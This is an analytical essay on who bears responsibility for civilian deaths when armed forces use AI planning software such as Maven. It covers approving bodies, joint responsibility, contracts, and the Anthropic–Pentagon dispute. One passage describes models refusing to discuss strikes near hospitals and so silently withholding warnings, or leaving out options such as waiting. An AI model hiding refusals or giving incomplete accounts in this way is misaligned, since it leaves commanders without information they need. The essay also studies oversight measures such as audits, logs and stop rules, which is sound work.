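Individual strikes can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less likely overall. In a study for Airwars published in November 2026, Shabibi examined how civilian harm from US operations in Somalia related to the arrival of the Maven software in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. Shabibi reports that the harm increased, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it.

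The headline of The Intercept's version of the study, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, suggests that the software caused the rise. A change over time can't establish this, because other things changed as well. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump had loosened the limits on strikes in parts of Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan. Loose oversight could have made commanders quicker both to try new software and to attack.

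Total harm to civilians can also rise if a force uses the software to carry out more strikes, even if the software makes each one safer. Whoever decided to use it that way would be responsible for the added harm.

A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not use it in the same months. Only the military could do this at present, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified. This secrecy also weakens the claim that Maven has made targeting more precise. Somalia should have been a good place to show an improvement, since Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

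## Whether responsibility can move to approving bodies and companies

The people who bore some responsibility for the Minab strike included database managers and a defence secretary as well as the commanders who approved it. Simpson expects this spread of responsibility to become more common as armed forces adopt decision-support systems, and expects much of the responsibility to move from commanders to the people who authorise the software and regulate its use.

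### From the commander to the approver

Simpson compares the commander to a doctor who uses diagnostic software. If the software gets better results than doctors, the doctor's job is to check that it suits the case and then adopt its recommendation. A commander would likewise check that a planning system suits the operation, and would then have little to do except accept its advice. The offices that tested and approved the system would be responsible for the advice.

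On this account, an official or a corporate body is always responsible, but there may be nobody to blame. Simpson extends this blameworthiness gap to planning software, provided that the expected good of using it outweighs the harm to innocent people.

The thesis fits well with the fact that an office which noticed the planning software rarely proposed waiting could have corrected every list of options, while the commander at the port could have corrected only one. But an approving body has to meet the same conditions for responsibility as anyone else. It must have known, or been able to find out, what it was approving, and had some control over how the force used it.

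### What the approver knows

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and a doctor who prescribes it for something else takes responsibility for that choice. Suppose that, after 3,000 trials without an error, a board approves the port headquarters' software for listing buildings that meet set criteria. A staff officer then asks the same chat window to draft attack options. The trials don't excuse the officer, because they tested a different task. But the board is responsible for leaving the chat window open to other requests, because it could easily have foreseen that staff would make them.

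Many approvals will leave a gap like this, because the operating envelope of a general-purpose model is so hard to specify. A board can still check afterwards how people use the system. Suppose staff send 10,000 prompts a day, and a reviewer reads a random 200 and finds that 30, or 15 per cent, fall outside the approved tasks. The true rate is probably between 10 and 20 per cent, which means 1,000 to 2,000 unapproved uses a day. At five minutes a prompt, the check takes about two working days. A board that knows this figure and does nothing can't plead ignorance, and because the check is so short, not having done it is a poor excuse.

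Approvers will find it harder to learn whether the advice was good. Simpson notes that once a commander adopts one course of action, nobody can observe what would have happened under another. This is a problem for the thesis, because approvers need that comparison more than the commander does. A drug regulator can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who didn't, but a military board has only exercises without a real enemy and operations that differ in many ways. The board could at least compare civilian harm in similar strikes with and without the software, since it has access to the classified records.

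The approver must also be identifiable. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's undersecretary for intelligence first oversaw Project Maven, and that the Biden administration split oversight between two agencies in 2022. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Maven Smart System moved entirely to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, and asked for options for moving it again later. An official who inherits a system this way did not approve it, and the official who did may have left.

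Feinberg's memo also made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. He signed it nine days after the Minab strike, before investigators could have established what went wrong. The memo supports long-term funding but doesn't approve any particular task, so it doesn't make him responsible for how staff use Maven. But he would have to explain the timing if the inquiry found that the software had contributed.

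### Joint responsibility

Because approving bodies are groups, blaming them can mean that no individual is blamed. The Nuremberg tribunal insisted in 1946 that people, not abstract entities, commit international crimes. Miller (2025) defends a kind of collective responsibility consistent with this, in which each member of a group answers for their own act and, jointly with the others, for the outcome.

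In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. An analyst studies drone video and concludes that he is, and an operator relies on that conclusion and fires. The analyst and the operator share the aim of killing the man if and only if they know he is laying a bomb, and neither would act without the other. Both are therefore responsible for the killing, although only the operator fired.

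The analyst, the lawyer and the commander at the port could be jointly responsible in the same way, but the software couldn't. Miller argues that if one machine identified the target and another fired, the second would depend on the first, but they would have no shared aim. A shared aim also seems to be missing if only the analyst is a machine. An army that replaces the analyst with a model therefore loses someone who was committed to getting the facts right.

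People further from the strike fit the account less well. A board that certified the port software presumably wanted it to help the force hit lawful targets, so it arguably shared the staff's aim. Engineers who built a general-purpose model and had never heard of the port may have had no aim concerning rockets. Miller can include them by a different argument, based on precaution, which holds that designers, manufacturers or commanders share responsibility for the results if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable enough to cause great harm. This is more plausible for the engineers, but it depends on what each of them could foresee, and a company that sells a general-purpose model can say that it foresaw very little.

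Miller's most useful suggestion is that institutions can close gaps in responsibility by redesigning jobs. If nobody at a headquarters has the task of finding out which options the software drops, the army can assign it to someone, who will then have to answer for neglecting it. The army also has to give that person access to the dropped options and time to read them.

Miller also thinks there may be grounds for holding whole units criminally liable for very bad outcomes. The unit could include people who only failed to prevent or report what others did, and commanders would face heavier punishment than subordinates. Miller would count only members who were themselves culpable, which avoids unfairly punishing a clerk for a strike that others planned. Prosecutors would still have difficulty proving who knew what.

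### Accepting responsibility in advance

In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed closing the responsibility gap with what they call a "moral gambit". People who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do something nobody predicted. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that if these people go ahead, they must willingly accept responsibility for unpredicted outcomes too, and hope that none occur. The proposal also includes safeguards such as audits, decision-makers who understand the system, and a process for putting mistakes right.

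Officials who accept responsibility for planning software when they approve it know before the first strike that they will have to answer for the results. But if nobody could have foreseen a death, a promise to take the blame doesn't make an official blameworthy for it, just as a father who offers to serve his son's prison sentence isn't guilty of the son's crime. The promise can still create duties, such as explaining what happened, compensating the relatives or resigning.

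Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because they think nobody may gamble this way with other people's lives. Their reasoning seems to apply to strike-planning software too, which isn't itself a weapon but helps people decide whom to kill. A critic could reply that every commander who fires artillery near a town gambles with bystanders' lives. The reply has some force, but Taddeo and Blanchard object specifically to systems that choose targets unpredictably. They might therefore accept a tested workflow with fixed limits, but probably not an open-ended agent that proposes targets.

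Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armed forces would punish anyone for a lost gambit. His main example is the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, after which the heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary agreed. He also cites Amnesty International's finding that US military justice relies heavily on soldiers' own reports, and that commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even when it might call their own judgement into question. The Kabul inquiry found no violation of law, so the lack of punishment doesn't prove that anyone escaped deserved blame. But Central Command oversaw operations in Afghanistan and helped decide that case, and it was later holding the findings on its own strike at Minab.

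Effective accountability can also make officials too cautious. Chomanski compares the situation to one at the US Food and Drug Administration in the early 1980s, when reviewers were ready to approve the first genetically engineered human insulin after four months. Reviews then took more than two and a half years on average. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

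This comparison fits approving bodies better than commanders, who are often under pressure to act. A board that is held responsible only for deaths caused by software it approved might reject a tool that would have found the families at the port, and nobody would connect their deaths with the rejection. An army could counter this by requiring written reasons for refusals as well as approvals, and reviewing both.

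### Rules for approving software

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, also covers semi-autonomous ones. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, so it identifies the kind of approver that Simpson's thesis needs. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It may therefore cover a target-ranking program that is part of a weapon, but it does not cover a similar program on a headquarters screen, even if a person makes the final decision in both cases.

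The current directive dates from 2023. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for an update to the directive's definitions in July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by December. Congress may act first. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that a House committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that "materially influence" planning, target development or the choice of weapons. That wording would cover the port software and much of Maven.

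Legal review is another way to identify an approver. The First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. Planning software doesn't obviously count as a means or method of warfare, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat it as one. A lawyer could check whether software with a fixed template follows the no-strike list and requires a recent check for residents, but would have no definite use to review if the software were an open chat window. Lawyers would also have to repeat the review whenever the supplier changed the model.

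Section 1533 of the US defence act for 2026 concerns a Pentagon team for assessing and overseeing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect this team to develop a standard assessment framework and want more testing in the meantime. The team could become a real approving body, because it would know what each model had been tested for. But a good test result would not show that a particular headquarters had connected the model to up-to-date housing records. A useful certificate would state which model version, tasks and kinds of data it covered, so that local commanders knew what they still had to check.

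International rules are at a much earlier stage. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

Rules on autonomous weapons would not normally cover software whose proposals a commander has to approve. The drafters could extend the rules by not counting an approval if the person lacks the time or information to refuse. The ship's gun that Simpson imagines would then be an autonomous weapon even while its operator held down the button. The port software would probably remain outside the rules, because the commander had time to ask about residents.

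### What the companies decide

The port commander might never have met some of the people who decided what appeared on the screen. Several companies and offices can each make a choice that hides the option of waiting.

| Choice | Who might make it | How waiting could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's developer releases it, and the armed force or platform company selects it | A new version proposes delay less often |
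| Refusals | The model's developer, through training | The model declines to discuss a building with children in it |
| Standing instructions | The platform company or headquarters staff | The instructions ask only for ways to attack |
| Data links | The platform company and whoever manages the records | Nobody connects the housing records |
| The question | An analyst | The analyst asks only about rockets |

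Public accounts of Maven don't fully show who makes which of these choices. A missing option could be the fault of a developer, a contractor or an officer, and the screen would look much the same in each case.

Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) describes a broader change behind this, in which states rely on private systems to produce, organise and interpret the knowledge on which military decisions depend. Contractors have long trained troops and maintained equipment, but companies such as Palantir, the article's main example, also affect what commanders notice. Their software selects the information commanders see about the battlefield and makes some threats more prominent. Outsiders often can't inspect how it does this, and users may come to depend on it too much to give it up. Inspectors may have no way to check why a building was ranked at the top of a list, even if they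 can check where a missile went.

The article concludes that responsibility becomes harder to locate but does not disappear. A company's share should depend on how much it decided. If officers wrote the ranking rule and engineers coded it correctly, the officers are responsible for the rule. If engineers chose a default setting that no officer examined, the company made a military judgement. The company is then responsible for the default, and the armed forces are responsible for accepting it unexamined.

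Maven's history supports the article's point about dependence, though more for the platform than for the language model. During the dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said he hadn't been able to switch easily to other models, but in September he reported that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier. According to CSIS, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion in 2027 funding for Maven and a related system. If the money is approved, the companies supplying the models may change while Palantir's software continues to connect the models to the data.

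### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. There are few firsthand accounts of the later dispute (CDR Salamander, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, 2026), so the chronology in a federal appeals court's opinion is especially useful. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude in "lethal autonomous warfare" or for mass surveillance of Americans.

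In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar terms, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months.

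Both sides of the contract dispute have a reasonable case. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its supporters can argue that elected officials and courts should set the limits of military force, and that commanders can't make plans that depend on a supplier who might object during a war. Anthropic wanted assurances about fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its supporters can argue that a company may decline to sell its product for uses it considers dangerous, and that the Pentagon had previously accepted these terms.

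The designation went further than ending a contract, because it required other companies to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

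The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude posed a national-security risk covered by a 2018 law on government purchasing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings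 in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether usage limits create responsibility

These court cases concern purchasing, free speech and fair procedure, so they don't settle who is responsible for a strike. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the port strike, because no weapon there chose its own target and the surveillance wasn't of Americans. US forces used Claude in Maven during the war with Iran while Anthropic was defending those limits.

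A company that limits how customers use its model keeps some control over that use. If it learns that a customer is breaking the limit and continues to supply the model, it shares responsibility for what follows. But it may not learn much about what happens on a classified network, and a limit it can't check gives it little practical control. Dropping the limit wouldn't free the company from responsibility. Sparrow's designers could pass the risk to the buyer only by warning that their system might attack the wrong targets. Likewise, a company that knows its model tends to leave residents out of summaries has to tell the buyer, whatever the contract allows.

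If the Pentagon insists on "any lawful use" of a model, it is responsible for finding out which uses the model is fit for, and can't leave that to the supplier. A use can be lawful even though nobody has tested the model for it. Summarising reports about a village is lawful, for example, but the model may miss half the references to children. The Pentagon can't fairly blame a supplier for failing to warn about a task that the supplier had no reason to expect.

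Refusals built into a model can be harder to notice than limits in a contract, which lawyers on both sides can read. A commander may never discover that a model has refused to help with part of a plan. If it refuses to discuss a strike near a hospital, the staff may lose a warning about the patients as well as a way to attack. The developer is responsible for these losses if it could have foreseen them. It could reduce the danger by making the software show every refusal and by publishing the subjects on which refusals are common.

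### Named officers, records and reviews

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Relatives and investigators would then at least know whom to ask. But naming an officer does not give that officer the time or authority to stop a strike, and the officer could easily take the blame for an engineer's mistake. The proposal would work better if it named both an officer with the power to refuse the strike, who would answer for it, and an official who would answer for approving that version of the software for that task. At the port, investigators could ask the officer why nobody checked for residents, and the official whether trials had shown that the software rarely proposed waiting.

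They also want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process. If each target gets four ten-minute reviews, 340 targets a day, roughly the average in the Iran campaign, would require about ten reviewers on duty around the clock. At 5,000 targets a day, it would take about 139. The rule would therefore limit how fast a force could strike unless it hired more reviewers, and that limit may be the rule's main benefit.

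Reviewing targets one by one still wouldn't reveal options the software had left out, so a force would have to look for these separately. Each week, an experienced planner could write down options for 20 past cases before seeing the software's lists. If the planner listed waiting as an option in eight cases and the software listed it in one, the approving official would have a pattern to investigate.

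Records help only if someone outside the command can read them. A Small Wars Journal article recommends keeping system logs and also recording who reviewed an output, who could override it and how anyone disagreed with it. Investigators would learn more from a note that an analyst asked for another day of surveillance and a superior refused than from the model's account of its own reasoning. The article accepts that companies need not publish every trade secret, as long as the appropriate authorities can examine the records. Armed forces would have to write that access into their contracts before an accident, while the supplier still wants the sale.

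Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", borrowed from software companies that halt new releases when a service fails too often. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. The rule would not require proof of fault, so it could take effect while investigators were still deciding who was to blame.

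Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, according to Hudson. Suspending it entirely could therefore stop a campaign, which would give commanders a strong motive to deny that the evidence was credible. A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. After Minab, for instance, the Pentagon could have suspended strikes on fixed sites with outdated records until someone had rechecked each site, while still allowing attacks on missile launchers that were about to fire.
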